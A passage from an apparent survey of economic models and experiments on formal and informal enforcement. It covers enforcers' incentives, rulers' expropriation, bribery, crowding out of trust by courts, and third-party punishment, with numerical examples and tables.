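In the model so far, legal enforcement deters all cheating once people pay for it. But a judge may prefer to let the weaver go rather than investigate him, pursue him and make him pay. If traders expect that, the court deters nobody. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore treat enforcers as players in the game, who punish only if it leaves them better off.

### A group with one enforcer

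The simplest model has k producers and one enforcer, and everyone sees what everyone else does. In each period, every producer chooses a level of cooperation x, such as hours of work on a shared canal. This costs the producer x and gives every other member of the group, including the enforcer, a benefit of f(x). The benefit rises with x, but each extra hour adds less. The enforcer then chooses how hard to punish each producer. A punishment of y costs the enforcer y and harms the producer by g(y). The cost includes investigating, chasing and catching a cheat, so g measures how effective a society's enforcement is, not how cruel it can be.

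In one arrangement, every producer does an amount of work x. If one does less, the enforcer punishes that producer once, and everybody carries on as before. If the enforcer fails to punish, all producers stop working for good.

A producer who shirks saves x and suffers g(y), so producers work if

x ≤ g(y).

An enforcer who lets a shirker off saves y today, but loses f(x) from each of the k producers in every later period. The enforcer therefore punishes if

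y ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × k × f(x).

The most cooperation this arrangement can sustain is the level at which both conditions hold with equality.

Without an enforcer, k + 1 producers can only threaten to stop working. A shirker then loses the others' work but saves x in every period, so the condition is x ≤ δ × k × f(x). The factor 1/(1 − δ) is missing because a producer who shirks saves effort every period, while an enforcer who doesn't punish saves the cost of a punishment only once. Having an enforcer is therefore more advantageous when players are more patient.

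Suppose there are eleven people, with f(x) = √x, g(y) = y and δ = 0.3. The efficient level of work is 25 each. Eleven producers without an enforcer can sustain only 9 each, though they could reach 25 if δ were 0.5 or more. If one of them becomes an enforcer, the other ten can sustain 18.4 each. The group's total payoff rises from 231 to 245 per period, although one fewer person works. But each producer gets 20.2 instead of 21, because the enforcer benefits from the canal without digging and gets 42.9. The producers would gain only if the enforcer gave up some of that payoff, which would also weaken the enforcer's reason to punish.

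Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that a group does better with producers alone than with an enforcer if the first unit of the enforcer's effort harms a cheat by no more than (1 − δ)/(1 + δk). This threshold is 0.175 in the example and falls to 0.023 with 100 producers, so a larger group can benefit from a much less effective enforcer.

### The size of the enforcer's stake

The enforcer's stake in continued cooperation is proportional to the number of producers served. Enforcers can have this stake without using the canal. In one interpretation of the model, they tax what the producers make and lose that revenue if cooperation ends.

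Suppose a judge in the running example receives 0.01 per period from each person she serves, and would lose this income if she let a cheat go. With a δ of 0.95, the future income she would lose is worth 0.19 per person. If punishing a cheat costs her 50, she will do it only if she serves at least 264 people. In a village of 100, she would lose only 19, so she lets the cheat go unless each villager pays her about 0.026 per period instead of 0.01.

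An enforcer's stake in enforcing grows with the number of people each enforcer serves, not with the size of the population. In the large version of the model, (k + l)n people form n random groups in every period, each with k producers and l enforcers. As long as everyone sees what happens in every group, the enforcer's condition is the same as before, with k still the number of producers in one group. If a country has ten times as many producers and ten times as many police, each officer's stake is unchanged. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that modern technology has helped specialised enforcement by letting each enforcer monitor more dealings at once.

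Community enforcement still keeps the enforcers honest, but a town now has to watch one judge instead of thousands of traders, which takes far less information. The town must still be able to find out when the judge fails. If the chance of this fades with population like the public news in the earlier example, her stake is 0.19N × exp(−N/200). This peaks at 14 in a town of 200 and then falls, so at a fee of 0.01 no town size makes a punishment costing 50 credible. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent at any size, a town of 2,632 people is large enough.

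A whole society may seem unlikely to stop cooperating because one official failed to act. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a hierarchy in which each level of enforcers punishes the level below, so only those at the top face a general collapse of cooperation. If enforcers of equal rank can punish one another, producers have to stop working for only one period. In the example, dismissing the judge would cost her the same income without interrupting trade, if someone had the power to dismiss her.

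### Why the neighbours should carry on

Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a cheat can be punished less when both the enforcer and the neighbours respond than when the enforcer acts alone. The enforcer punishes only because cooperation will continue afterwards. If the neighbours respond to the cheating by working less, then for each unit of benefit the cheat loses, the enforcer also loses one and will put one unit less effort into punishing. That reduces the harm to the cheat by g′(y), the harm done by the last unit of the enforcer's effort. If g′(y) is more than 1, the neighbours' response leaves the cheat better off.

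If each unit of the enforcer's effort always does at least one unit of harm, no equilibrium sustains more cooperation than the one in which only enforcers punish cheating, and they punish each offence only once. This holds whatever the value of the producers' work. Spreading the punishment for each offence over several periods would not help, because someone who always shirked would then suffer part of it later, and less in total.

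If punishment is less effective, the best arrangement adds "repentance". The enforcer punishes the cheat, and in the next period the others stop working while the cheat works for their benefit. For some punishment technologies of intermediate effectiveness, it is best for the others to work less rather than stop. The table continues the example with eleven people and shows how much each producer works.

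| Harm to the cheat per unit of enforcer's effort | Enforcer alone | Enforcer plus repentance | No enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 22.2 | 19.8 | 9 |
| 1 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 12.2 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 9 |

When each unit of effort does 0.5 of harm, each producer works more under the mixture than with no enforcer, but the total payoff is 227 instead of 231 because one fewer person produces. The extra work makes up for the lost labour once each unit of effort does about 0.58 of harm.

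Population growth barely affects the choice between enforcers alone and a mixture. With ten producers and one enforcer in each group, enforcers alone become best at an effectiveness of 1 when there is a single group and 0.9 when there are very many.

Much more depends on whether people can single out the cheat. Nobody can easily cut off water to one farmer's field without affecting the rest of the canal, but traders can refuse to deal with one weaver. In an extension, Acemoglu and Wolitzky suppose that an enforcer loses γ units of benefit, where γ is between 0 and 1, for each unit he withholds from a cheat. Relying on enforcers alone is then best only if each unit of their effort does at least 1/γ units of harm, which is five units when γ is 0.2. If the enforcer loses nothing by a boycott, it is always worth adding. The case for leaving punishment entirely to officials is therefore strong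 for public goods and for dealings among producers who don't know whom they are working with, but weak for a trade like diamonds, where dealers know whom to shun.

### When people see only part of what happens

People in a large society may know only about their own dealings and perhaps a few others. Acemoglu and Wolitzky could not find the best arrangement for this general case, but they compare relying on enforcers alone with contagion, in which cheating itself sets off a spreading collapse of cooperation. Loss of trust in enforcers spreads more slowly than contagion because people react only when they see both the cheating and the failure to punish it. This delay gives an enforcer less to lose by not punishing. If the judge's income stopped only 20 periods after a failure, she would need to serve 735 people instead of 264.

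Even so, enforcers sustain more cooperation than contagion does if punishment is effective enough or people are patient enough. Wolitzky had shown earlier that no arrangement without enforcers sustains more cooperation than contagion in this kind of setting, so under these conditions the best arrangement must use enforcers somehow. When people are very patient, the advantage may be worthless, since both arrangements can then sustain more work than is efficient.

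If people also learn what happened in the last group each of their current partners belonged to, anyone who cheats under contagion, or any enforcer who fails to punish, faces the consequences in the next period, however large the population. Under one further condition on the amount of work, enforcers can then sustain as much cooperation as if everybody saw everything. If the enforcers see everything, as a police force that pools its information might, leaving punishment to them alone is again the best arrangement among those in which producers treat partners from the same group alike.

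It need not be best when producers know more than enforcers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky construct a "three strikes and you're out" equilibrium for four producers and two enforcers. A producer who has seen all three offences stops cooperating, but the enforcer, who has not, expects cooperation to continue and so is still willing to punish. The cheat therefore loses the producer's cooperation and is also punished by the enforcer. This raises cooperation only slightly, from 493.827 to 493.830.

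Enforcers also make cooperation less fragile. The town of 10,000 in the earlier example made about one mistake per period, and each was enough to set off contagion. With enforcers, a mistake leads to a punishment and trade goes on. Trust collapses only if an enforcer also errs. If enforcers err in one case out of 10,000, the town can expect a collapse about once in 10,000 periods.

### Rulers who can take as well as punish

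Officials who can punish a cheat can usually also rob an honest trader. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that the same threat deters officials from failing to punish cheats and from robbing people, provided robbery is as easy to observe. But the two temptations grow differently with population. Punishing one cheat costs the judge 50 however many people she serves, so she becomes more reliable as the population grows. A ruler who could seize 1 from everyone would gain twice as much from twice as many people, but the fees the ruler would lose would double too. To make honesty worthwhile for the ruler, each person would therefore have to pay at least 1/19, or about 0.053, per period, whatever the size of the population.

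Zanarone and Aldashev, in *Endogenous Enforcement Institutions*, compare a ruler who holds all the force with one who leaves strong individuals their own means of coercion and rewards them for punishing wrongdoers. When the ruler holds all the force, strong individuals can no longer rob each other, so penalties only have to deter breaches of contract. They can therefore be milder, which makes them easier to make credible. But the ruler is then tempted to steal. Zanarone and Aldashev conclude that concentrating force works better when force is limited and hard to use, for instance because people resist it.

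A later version of the model, Aldashev and Zanarone's *Endogenous Enforcement Institutions* (2014), examines when people should rely on a state at all. Suppose an employer owes a worker a wage of 1, which just covers the worker's effort, and the ruler can seize half of it. Without state enforcement, future gains from the relationship must be worth at least 1.5, because they must offset both the 1 the employer would keep by not paying and the 0.5 the ruler would gain by seizing half the wage.

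If the ruler can punish employers who don't pay, and hears of 80 per cent of breaches, a punishment of 1/0.8, or 1.25, deters them. Each unit of harm costs the ruler 0.2 to inflict, so this punishment costs 0.25. The ruler can be tempted to save that 0.25 by not punishing, or to seize 0.5. Future gains have to outweigh only the larger amount, so the state can work when they are worth just 0.5. If force is expensive enough, however, private agreements do better, even where a court could verify every breach.

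Better courts would not help in this example. If the ruler heard of every breach, the cost of punishing would fall from 0.25 to 0.2, but seizing the wage would still bring in 0.5. Courts start to matter when punishing costs more than 0.4 per unit of harm, or when there is a limit on what the ruler can seize.

Aldashev and Zanarone tested this on former European colonies. More effective courts increased foreign investment and income per person only where the executive faced enough constraints. To separate cause from effect, they used differences in courts that trace back to legal origins and differences in constraints on rulers that trace back to population density in the 1500s. Legal origins and early population density could each have affected investment in other ways, so the test is suggestive at best. In the published version, Aldashev and Zanarone (2017) report that faster courts harm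 development where political power is relatively unconstrained. They also find that a more powerful ruler is less tempted to neglect enforcement and more tempted to expropriate. So if a larger population gives a ruler a stronger army, it should make idle courts less of a concern and confiscation more of one.

### Agreeing on what to punish

The threat to stop cooperating when a judge fails depends on everyone recognising a failure. Honest people may disagree about whether damp cloth is cheating, or whether a small fine was punishment enough. Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, treat this disagreement as the main problem that law solves. In their model, which has no police, wrongdoers face only collective punishment, such as a general refusal to deal with them. Each person begins with a private view of what counts as wrong. An institution that publicly classifies conduct as acceptable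 or unacceptable lets people punish the same acts and expect others to join in.

Suppose δ is 0.5, so the weaver's future deals are worth 2 in total. Padding a bale gains him 1, so he is deterred only if at least half of the other traders would refuse to deal with him. If only 40 per cent would regard the padding as cheating, he goes ahead. A public ruling that leads another 10 per cent to join them deters him, even though nobody has gained the power to use force. Hadfield and Weingast see this kind of legal order in medieval Iceland, in California during the Gold Rush and in modern international trade.

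Making a ruling takes about as much effort for a thousand people as for a million, and rulings are more useful where people's views differ more, so this kind of law can help a growing population. But people must still hear the ruling, recognise the offender and be willing to lose a deal, so such law does not remove the limits that poor information places on community enforcement. The paper is an existence proof, as the International Center for Law & Economics notes in its summary, and does not estimate how large such a community could be.

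In a later review, Hadfield and Weingast object that scholars who start with an authority able to impose penalties assume away the hardest part of building a legal order. They also claim, according to Econlib, that even governments cannot sustain the rule of law without substantial private enforcement. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, this claim holds for the enforcers, because only the public's reaction keeps them honest, but officials can often deter ordinary cheats better without private enforcement.

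### Bribes

Harsher penalties can make officials less reliable because they increase the bribe a cheat is willing to pay. A cheat facing a fine of 2 would pay up to 2 to avoid it. A judge who takes the bribe also saves the 50 that punishing would cost her, so she gains up to 52. If she serves 1,000 people, she stands to lose 190 on discovery, and she stays honest only if the chance of discovery is at least 27 per cent. With a fine of 100, the cheat can offer 100, and the required chance rises to 79 per cent.

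*Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2013) finds a related danger in an evolutionary model, where people copy strategies that earn high payoffs. Random groups of five, drawn from a population of 100, play a game in which each member can contribute 1 to a common fund. The fund triples and all five share it equally, including those who gave nothing. People can also stay out of the game for a safe payoff of 1.

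Some contributors are peer punishers, who each pay 0.7 to fine a free-rider 0.7. Others are pool punishers, who pay 0.7 in advance to a central authority that fines everyone who has not paid it, including peer punishers. Without corruption, pool punishers take over the population. Abdallah and colleagues then add bribers, who contribute nothing to the fund and pay the authority 0.35 not to fine them. The table shows each strategy's long-run share of the population. Its last column adds hybrids, who pay the authority and also punish free-riders themselves.

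| Strategy | Lenient central fines | Severe central fines | Severe fines, with hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer punishers | 93% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Pool punishers | 1% | 35% | 1% |
| Hybrids | – | – | 96% |
| Contributors who never punish | 1% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Free-riders | 2% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Bribers | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| People who stay out | 2% | 20% | 1% |

About 95 per cent of people contribute when central fines are lenient, but only 49 per cent when they are severe. Severe fines drive out the peer punishers, the only people who still punished those who bribed their way out of fines. When hybrids are possible, severe fines do no harm and about 98 per cent contribute.

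Weak central punishment is better in this model because the authority treats private punishers as offenders, which many real legal systems do not do. Abdallah and colleagues count lawsuits, jury service and voting against incumbents among the ways citizens can punish legitimately while still paying their taxes. The authority in the model also accepts every bribe at a fixed price, so the model cannot show whether a larger stake or closer scrutiny would keep officials honest.

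Population growth alone does not drive out the peer punishers. Under lenient fines, their long-run share in a population of M is M/(M + 7), which rises from 93 per cent at 100 people to 99 per cent at 1,000. But the groups still have only five members, and each peer punisher can identify and fine every free-rider in the group. Citizens in a large population can make up for a corrupt authority if they deal with one another in small groups where they can see who has cheated.

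## What law does to informal cooperation when both are available

Most people can both sue a cheat and stop dealing with one, and each option changes how well the other works. The comparisons so far have mostly treated law and informal enforcement as alternatives, with people relying on whichever leaves them better off. Law can make informal honesty harder to sustain, because someone who has lost a partner's trust can still trade under contract. Economists call this crowding out. Law can also strengthen informal sanctions, for example when neighbours learn from a conviction whom to avoid.

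### A contract to fall back on

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy analysed crowding out in 1994, and Dixit presents a simple version of their argument. Two partners can rely on trust or on a formal contract, which is worth less to them because a court can act only on what an outsider can verify. If one partner breaks the other's trust, they use contracts from then on. Honesty requires

V(cheat) + V(formal contract) / r ≤ V(honest) + V(honest) / r,

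where each V is a payoff for one period and r is the discount rate, (1 − δ)/δ. Dividing by r converts a payoff in every later period into a present value. The left side is the value of cheating once and using contracts afterwards, and the right side is the value of staying honest. The condition can also take the form

gain from cheating once ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × (honest payoff − contract payoff).

This is the earlier condition for a fixed pair, except that a cheat now falls back on contracts instead of on mutual cheating.

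Suppose the weaver and the farmer have a δ of 0.5, so that a loss of 1 in every later period has a present value of 1. Trust gives each of them 2 per period. Cheating gains 1 once but leaves them with only contracts afterward. If a contract yields 0.8 per period, cheating forfeits 1.2 in present value, so both stay honest. If better courts raise the yield to 1.2, cheating forfeits only 0.8, so trust fails and each partner gets 1.2 per period instead of 2. Further improvements in the courts raise this payoff, but it returns to 2 only when a contract is as good as trust.

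Better courts do little harm to patient partners. Trust fails only when a contract yields more than 2 − (1 − δ)/δ, which is 1.947 at a δ of 0.95, and by then contracts are nearly as good as trust. Partners who are only just patient enough to trust each other without law lose the most.

Population growth can bring this about if it makes contracts cheaper by spreading a court's fixed cost over more users. Replacing court fees with taxes also makes contracts more attractive relative to trust, and trust harder to sustain, because partners who trust each other avoid the fees but pay the taxes whether they sue or not.

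Dixit notes that the same reasoning applies to any outside option. In Kranton's model of reciprocal exchange, for example, a large market weakens partnerships because people who lose a partner can buy from strangers.

### Networks when contracts become cheap

In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's base model, each person can trust at most 56 partners when δ is 0.85. They then add law, so that in every trade the person choosing can either rely on trust within their network or pay c for a contract with the best trader outside it. Courts enforce every contract perfectly. With more than 900 outsiders to choose from, the best outside trade is worth about 0.999, so the chooser writes a contract only if the best trade inside the network is worth less than about 0.999 − c.

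The table gives the largest number of partners people can trust and, in brackets, the share of trades that use a contract.

| Cost of a contract, c | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.85 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 29 (0%) | 56 (0%) | 189 (0%) |
| 0.08 | 26 (11%) | 56 (1%) | 189 (0%) |
| 0.06 | 22 (25%) | 54 (3%) | 189 (0%) |
| 0.04 | 10 (66%) | 49 (13%) | 189 (0%) |
| 0.02 | 0 (100%) | 13 (76%) | 185 (2%) |

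At a δ of 0.85, reducing the cost of a contract from 0.99 to 0.08 does not change the size of networks at all. Reducing it from 0.08 to 0.06 removes two partners, and reducing it to 0.02 removes another 41. The total fall from 56 to 13 is 77 per cent. (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson describe it as almost 60 per cent, which does not match their own figures.)

Networks shrink because contracts limit what a cheat can lose. A cheat who loses a partner has a worse choice of trades inside the network, but can always get about 0.999 − c by contract outside it, even with the partner they cheated. This minimum hardly matters when c is 0.08, because the best of 56 partners almost always offers more. When c is 0.02, the minimum is 0.979, and the best of 56 partners would offer less than that in 30 per cent of trades.

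When c is 0.02, people would use contracts in 30 per cent of trades if they could keep all 56 partners. They actually use contracts in 76 per cent of trades because they can trust only 13 partners.

This is why people can become worse off as law gets cheaper. At a δ of 0.85, the formulas in the paper imply that the average trade is worth 0.9825 without law and 0.9826 when a contract costs 0.08. If networks kept their 56 members, cutting the cost to 0.02 would raise the average to 0.9877, because people could replace their worst trades with better ones. But networks shrink, and with only 13 partners, people have to pay for a contract in three trades out of four, so the average falls to 0.9816.

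The harm in this example is only about 0.1 per cent, and it disappears if contracts become cheap enough. Using contracts for every trade would leave everyone better off than trust alone if c were below about 0.0165. Less patient people gain at higher values of c. At a δ of 0.75, contracts with a c of 0.02 eliminate their networks, but the average value of a trade rises from 0.967 to 0.979 because those networks were small to begin with.

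The table also suggests that where few people use the courts, the reason may simply be that courts are too expensive. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson offer this as an alternative to the view that law is irrelevant in some societies for cultural reasons. They predict that as law becomes cheaper, networks will shrink first in trades where people are impatient or cheating is tempting. For instance, at a δ of 0.85, a contract cost of 0.04 is low enough to eliminate networks if the gain from cheating is 0.0003 instead of 0.0001.

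### Large deals and small ones

In these networks, only the victim punishes a cheater. Masten and Prüfer study how courts affect punishment by the wider community. In their model, traders live around a circle, as in Dixit's model, and never expect to meet the same partner again. They refuse to deal with a new partner if they hear that the partner cheated last time.

Such a community protects small deals better than large ones, because the gain from cheating grows with the size of the present deal while the future trade at risk does not. Dixit speculated that if near neighbours were the most valuable partners, small communities could govern all trade by themselves. Masten and Prüfer find that the temptation to cheat neighbours may then be too strong, so community enforcement may work only for less valuable deals with distant partners.

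Courts protect only deals that are worth suing over, and inaccurate courts also fail to protect the largest deals. In Masten and Prüfer's numerical example, a party who cheats on a deal of size s gains 0.4s, and a victim who wins in court receives 1.5s. Suppose victims win only 20 per cent of valid claims, suing costs 0.3 and defending a lawsuit costs 0.2. A victim then expects to recover 0.3s and sues if s is at least 1. A cheat who is sued expects to lose 0.3s + 0.2. This deters cheating only if s is at most 2. If victims won at least 27 per cent of valid claims, there would be no upper limit.

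Communities can help an inaccurate court protect deals that it could not protect alone. On a deal of size 2.5, a cheat gains 1 and expects to lose 0.95 in court. If the cheat would also lose future trade worth 0.05, the combined loss equals the gain and the deal is safe, though neither penalty would be enough alone.

Courts weaken community enforcement. Suppose a weaver has cheated someone and a farmer knows it. If a court would protect the farmer's own deal with the weaver, the farmer has no reason to refuse the deal, because the threat of a lawsuit will keep the weaver honest this time. A known cheat therefore loses only the deals that no court protects.

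In the public-news example, the prospect of losing future deals worth 38 kept people honest in populations of up to 727. If a court could protect three-quarters of each person's deals, someone exposed as a cheat would lose only the remaining quarter, worth 9.5. People would then be honest in those unprotected deals only in populations of up to 450.

Fines and boycotts affect each other differently because a fine hurts a cheat whatever other traders do, while a boycott works only if they refuse to deal with the cheat. An effective court lets every outcast offer a deal that others can trust, which tempts them to break the boycott.

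Other explanations of crowding out depend on people's motives. Masten and Prüfer cite Macaulay's suggestion that appealing to legal obligations signals a lack of trust. They also cite Bénabou and Tirole, who argue that explicit incentives make it harder to tell whether someone behaves well out of good character. In Masten and Prüfer's own model, traders are equally selfish with and without courts, so crowding out can happen even if law has no effect on motives.

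### When the neighbours hear of a conviction

Courts can also give a community information it would otherwise lack. *The Incentive Complementarity Between Formal and Informal Enforcement* (Jackson and Xing, 2024) studies people who exchange some services within a small community and others with strangers on a market. If a court convicts someone of cheating on the market, the community may hear of it and exclude that person. Market cheats then risk losing their neighbours' help as well as paying a fine.

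An earlier version, *The Complementarity between Community and Government in Enforcing Norms and Contracts* (Jackson and Xing, 2019), includes a worked example. In every period, each person needs one task done, such as childcare or a repair. The task takes effort worth 1 if they do it themselves, 0.8 if a neighbour does it and 0.4 if a specialist on the market does it. By convention, people exchange a share s of tasks with neighbours and the rest on the market. Their discount factor δ is 20/21, so losing 1 in every later period has a present value of 20.

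Someone who fails to do a neighbour's task saves 0.8. The community then excludes them, and they must do their own community tasks for ever, losing 0.2 on each. The present value of that loss is 20 × 0.2 × s, or 4s. Neighbours therefore help one another only if s is at least 0.2.

Someone who fails to do a stranger's task saves 0.4. A court convicts them with probability p and fines them 0.5, and their community hears of half of all convictions. Market exchange is therefore honest if

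0.4 ≤ p × (0.5 + ½ × 4s).

If neighbours exchange none of the tasks, the court must convict 80 per cent of cheats to deter cheating. If they exchange a fifth of the tasks, a convicted cheat loses 0.9 on average instead of 0.5, so convicting 44 per cent is enough.

Suppose convicting cheats with probability p costs c × p per person. The table adds this to the cost of the tasks, so lower figures are better.

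| c | Market only | Best mix (community's share of tasks) | Community only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 (20%) | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.66 (20%) | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.74 (30%) | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.87 (46%) | 0.80 |

A mix is better than either extreme when c is between 0.225 and about 0.78. A specialist would do community tasks with half the effort, but these tasks save more in enforcement than they waste. The community's best share is 20 per cent until c reaches 0.405, then rises to 37.5 per cent at the upper end of the range.

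When enforcement is cheap, however, law still displaces the community, and does so abruptly. The community's share cannot be between 0 and 20 per cent, because neighbours with so little to lose would not help one another. When c falls below 0.225, the best share drops from 20 per cent to zero, and the court has to convict 80 per cent of cheats instead of 44 per cent. The market also disappears abruptly when c rises above 0.78, even though the example has no fixed costs.

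The advantage of a mix depends on whether neighbours hear about convictions. If they never did, one of the two extremes would always be best. In the example, a mix can be best only if they hear of at least 16 per cent of convictions. Publicity is therefore a cheap substitute for larger fines or more police. Jackson and Xing mention tattoos on offenders' faces in ancient China, public databases of malpractice suits and police logs in local newspapers. Such publicity can shame people even when that is not its aim.

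This mechanism can survive population growth better than ordinary gossip. The court only has to verify a stranger's complaint and make it known to the few people whose help the cheat needs, so the complaint can harm the cheat without spreading through a whole city.

Guilt and fear of divine punishment can also deter cheating. If guilt lowered people's payoff by 0.2 when they failed to do a task, the range of c in which a mix is best would become 0.4 to 1.56, ignoring the cost of instilling such beliefs. Guilt makes the market viable alone at higher enforcement costs, but it also widens the range in which a mix does better than the community alone. Jackson and Xing cite studies that find belief in moralising gods mainly in larger societies, where people deal more with strangers.

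### Wrongful convictions

Neighbours have good reason to exclude someone after a conviction only if courts mostly convict the guilty. Jackson and Xing therefore examine courts that sometimes convict honest people, through corruption or error. For each market task, a cheat's chance of conviction is (1 − γ)p and an honest person's is γp. If γ is 0.02, p is 0.44 and neighbours exchange a fifth of tasks, an honest person has nearly a 0.4 per cent chance per period of being wrongly excluded from their community.

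Because that small risk recurs in every period, it reduces the value of belonging to the community by about 7 per cent. Neighbours then have less reason to help one another, and exclusion becomes a weaker threat to market cheats. Courts also convict fewer cheats for the same money. The best response may be to rely more on the community, because courts work less well, or to rely less on it, because exclusion is a weaker deterrent. As γ rises, the range of costs in which a mix is best shrinks and eventually disappears.

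Perfect deterrence also raises a moral difficulty, because nobody in the model then cheats and every conviction is wrongful. If neighbours understand this and refuse to shun innocent people, convictions no longer lead to exclusion. Even the slightest corruption would then make the cost per person jump, for example from 0.66 to at least 0.72 when c is 0.4.

Jackson and Xing acknowledge that this case is extreme. If some people really did cheat, neighbours might tolerate a few wrongful convictions before ignoring the courts, so the drop would come at a higher level of corruption. They suggest that campaigns against the permanent exclusion of offenders from New York's public housing and against Chicago's gang database may be real examples of lost faith in the police.

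### Correlations across countries

Jackson and Xing (2018) compare countries in *The Interaction of Communities, Religion, Governments, and Corruption* and find that GDP is higher where the rule of law is stronger and where people are more confident that others in their community would help them. GDP also rises more steeply with the rule of law where that confidence is greater. The 2019 version, which moves the analysis to an online appendix, adds that this interaction between confidence and the rule of law is stronger where more people believe in hell.

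These patterns fit the model, but Jackson and Xing warn that they are not evidence of causation. Prosperity may both improve courts and make it easier for neighbours to help one another. The survey is also an indirect measure of the mechanism in the model, since people can count on their neighbours' help even where nobody hears about convictions or shuns those convicted.

### Information and outside options

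Whether law strengthens or weakens informal enforcement depends largely on what an excluded person can do next. In Jackson and Xing's model, a task takes half as much effort on the market as it takes a neighbour, so outcasts who could buy all their services there would be better off than before. Exclusion hurts them only because the model does not let people buy community services on the market. That restriction seems realistic for company, advice or emergency help, but less so for childcare, which people increasingly buy as countries become richer. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, in contrast, let a cheat write a contract with anyone.

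The models also differ in what people learn from courts. In Masten and Prüfer's model, traders spread news about each other, and courts only award damages. In Jackson and Xing's, neighbours learn of market cheating only if a court convicts someone, so courts provide information as well as another remedy for victims.

Both effects can occur together. In *Development and the Interaction of Enforcement Institutions*, consumers who cannot judge quality before they buy can invest in connections that make firms' reputations more effective. Efficient courts reduce their incentive to invest in these connections, but better-connected consumers lead to more efficient courts. Balmaceda (2024), in *Market and Non-Market Exchange and Market-Supporting Institutions*, finds that people gain from having both market and non-market exchange, even though markets crowd out some non-market exchange. In his model,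 better institutions increase non-market exchange in impatient, middle-income communities.

Deterring a cheat with both legal and reputational sanctions can be wasteful. Baker and Choi point out in *Crowding In* that lawsuits use up resources, while reputational sanctions can prevent worthwhile trades. The best combination balances these two losses.

The weaver's decision shows how information and outside options combine. Suppose he deals on trust, news of cheating gets out with probability q, and an outcast can still earn f per period from contracts. Leaving aside the victim's own refusal, honesty pays if

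1 ≤ 19 × q × (2 − f).

A court raises f if outcasts can use it, and raises q if it publicises its judgments. The table applies this to a town of 500, using the earlier formula for how news fades as population grows. The values of f and the 20 per cent chance of exposure are illustrative.

| | Chance of exposure, q | Outcast's payoff, f | Expected loss from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No court | 8.2% | 0 | 3.1 |
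| Court without publicity | 8.2% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Court with publicity | 20% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Court with publicity and better contracts | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

A court without publicity destroys trust in this town, because the expected loss from cheating falls below the gain of 1. Trust returns if the court publicizes cheating, but fails again with better contracts. In a town of 1,000, trust fails even without a court, because news of cheating rarely gets out. A court that raises the chance of exposure to 20 per cent makes trust possible there, as long as an outcast can earn no more than about 1.74 from contracts.

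## Experiments and evolutionary models of peer and central punishment

Most of the models so far assume that people punish only when it leaves them better off. In laboratory experiments, many people pay to punish a cheat they will never meet again, even if the cheat harmed somebody else. Informal punishment can therefore be stronger than in the models, but it can also be misdirected.

As in Abdallah and colleagues' model of bribery, peer punishers fine cheats themselves, while pool punishers pay a central body in advance to fine them.

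### Bystanders who pay to punish

Kamei (2018), in *Group Size Effect and Over-Punishment in the Case of Third Party Enforcement*, measured how bystanders' punishment changes as their number grows. The experiment involved 144 students at the University of York. In each group, two players faced a prisoner's dilemma. Each could keep 10 points or send them to the other player, who then received 30. Both ended with 45 points if both sent, and with 25 if neither did. If only one sent, the sender ended with 15 and the other with 55.

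Then 1, 2, 4 or 10 bystanders could punish the players. Each bystander could spend up to 20 points on each player, and every point spent took 3 points from that player. Bystanders had nothing to gain from punishing, because the game ended there. All the students decided in advance what they would do in both roles at every group size, and a computer then assigned the roles.

| Bystanders | Average spent by each on a player who cheated an honest partner | Total taken from that player | Players who were honest |
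|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 12 | 48% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 18 | 53% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 43 | 65% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 82 | 71% |

Dixit expected people to leave punishment to others, but bystanders here did so only a little. Each of ten bystanders spent a third less on punishment than a lone bystander did, so their total was still more than six times as large. About 56 per cent of bystanders punished the cheat, whether they were alone or among ten.

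Ten bystanders punished far more than they needed to. A player gained 10 points by cheating an honest partner, and the bystanders could have cancelled that gain by spending just over 3 points between them. They spent 27, enough to take 82 points from a player who had only 55. Even when both players had been honest, 18 per cent of the bystanders in the largest groups spent points on punishing them, and each player lost about 23 of their 45 points. An honest player could expect 27 points with one bystander and 13 with ten, although cheating was less common with ten.

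To find out why, Kamei asked 48 other students how much they expected their fellow bystanders to spend. They spent about one extra point for each extra point they expected from others. Kamei infers that bystanders dislike paying less than their peers. Alternatively, some people may enjoy punishing and assume that others do too.

Voting reduced the excess. In four more groups, ten bystanders voted on how much each of them should spend on punishment, and the median vote was binding on all ten. No group punished honest players. Three groups spent 1 or 2 points per bystander on a player who had cheated an honest partner, which was enough to deter cheating, and the fourth spent 5. However, two of the groups voted not to punish when both players cheated, so two players who expected each other to cheat would still have had no reason to be honest.

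People may respond differently when they are the victims. Kamei cites a 2007 experiment by Carpenter in which group members could punish those who free-rode on them, and each member spent less on punishment as groups grew. The number of victims may also matter less than expected. In Almenberg, Dreber and colleagues' (2010) *Third Party Reward and Punishment*, bystanders could punish or reward a person for how that person shared money. The bystanders' response did not change significantly when only the number of recipients increased.

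Larger groups do not always cooperate less. Kamei's review of earlier experiments finds that when many people play a prisoner's dilemma together, the share who cooperate tends to fall as the group grows, but the number who cooperate rises. In public goods games, where people contribute to a fund that grows and benefits the whole group, the effect of group size depends on how much each contribution returns to each member. People in larger groups give as much as people in small ones or more when that return is low, and as much or less when it is high.

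### Leaving punishment to others

The temptation to leave punishment to others matters more when groups play repeatedly, because people can see who earns most and copy them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, illustrate this with a mutual-aid game. Each player can give 1, which is tripled and shared equally among the other players. If everyone gives, each player gains 2, but any player can gain 1 more by giving nothing.

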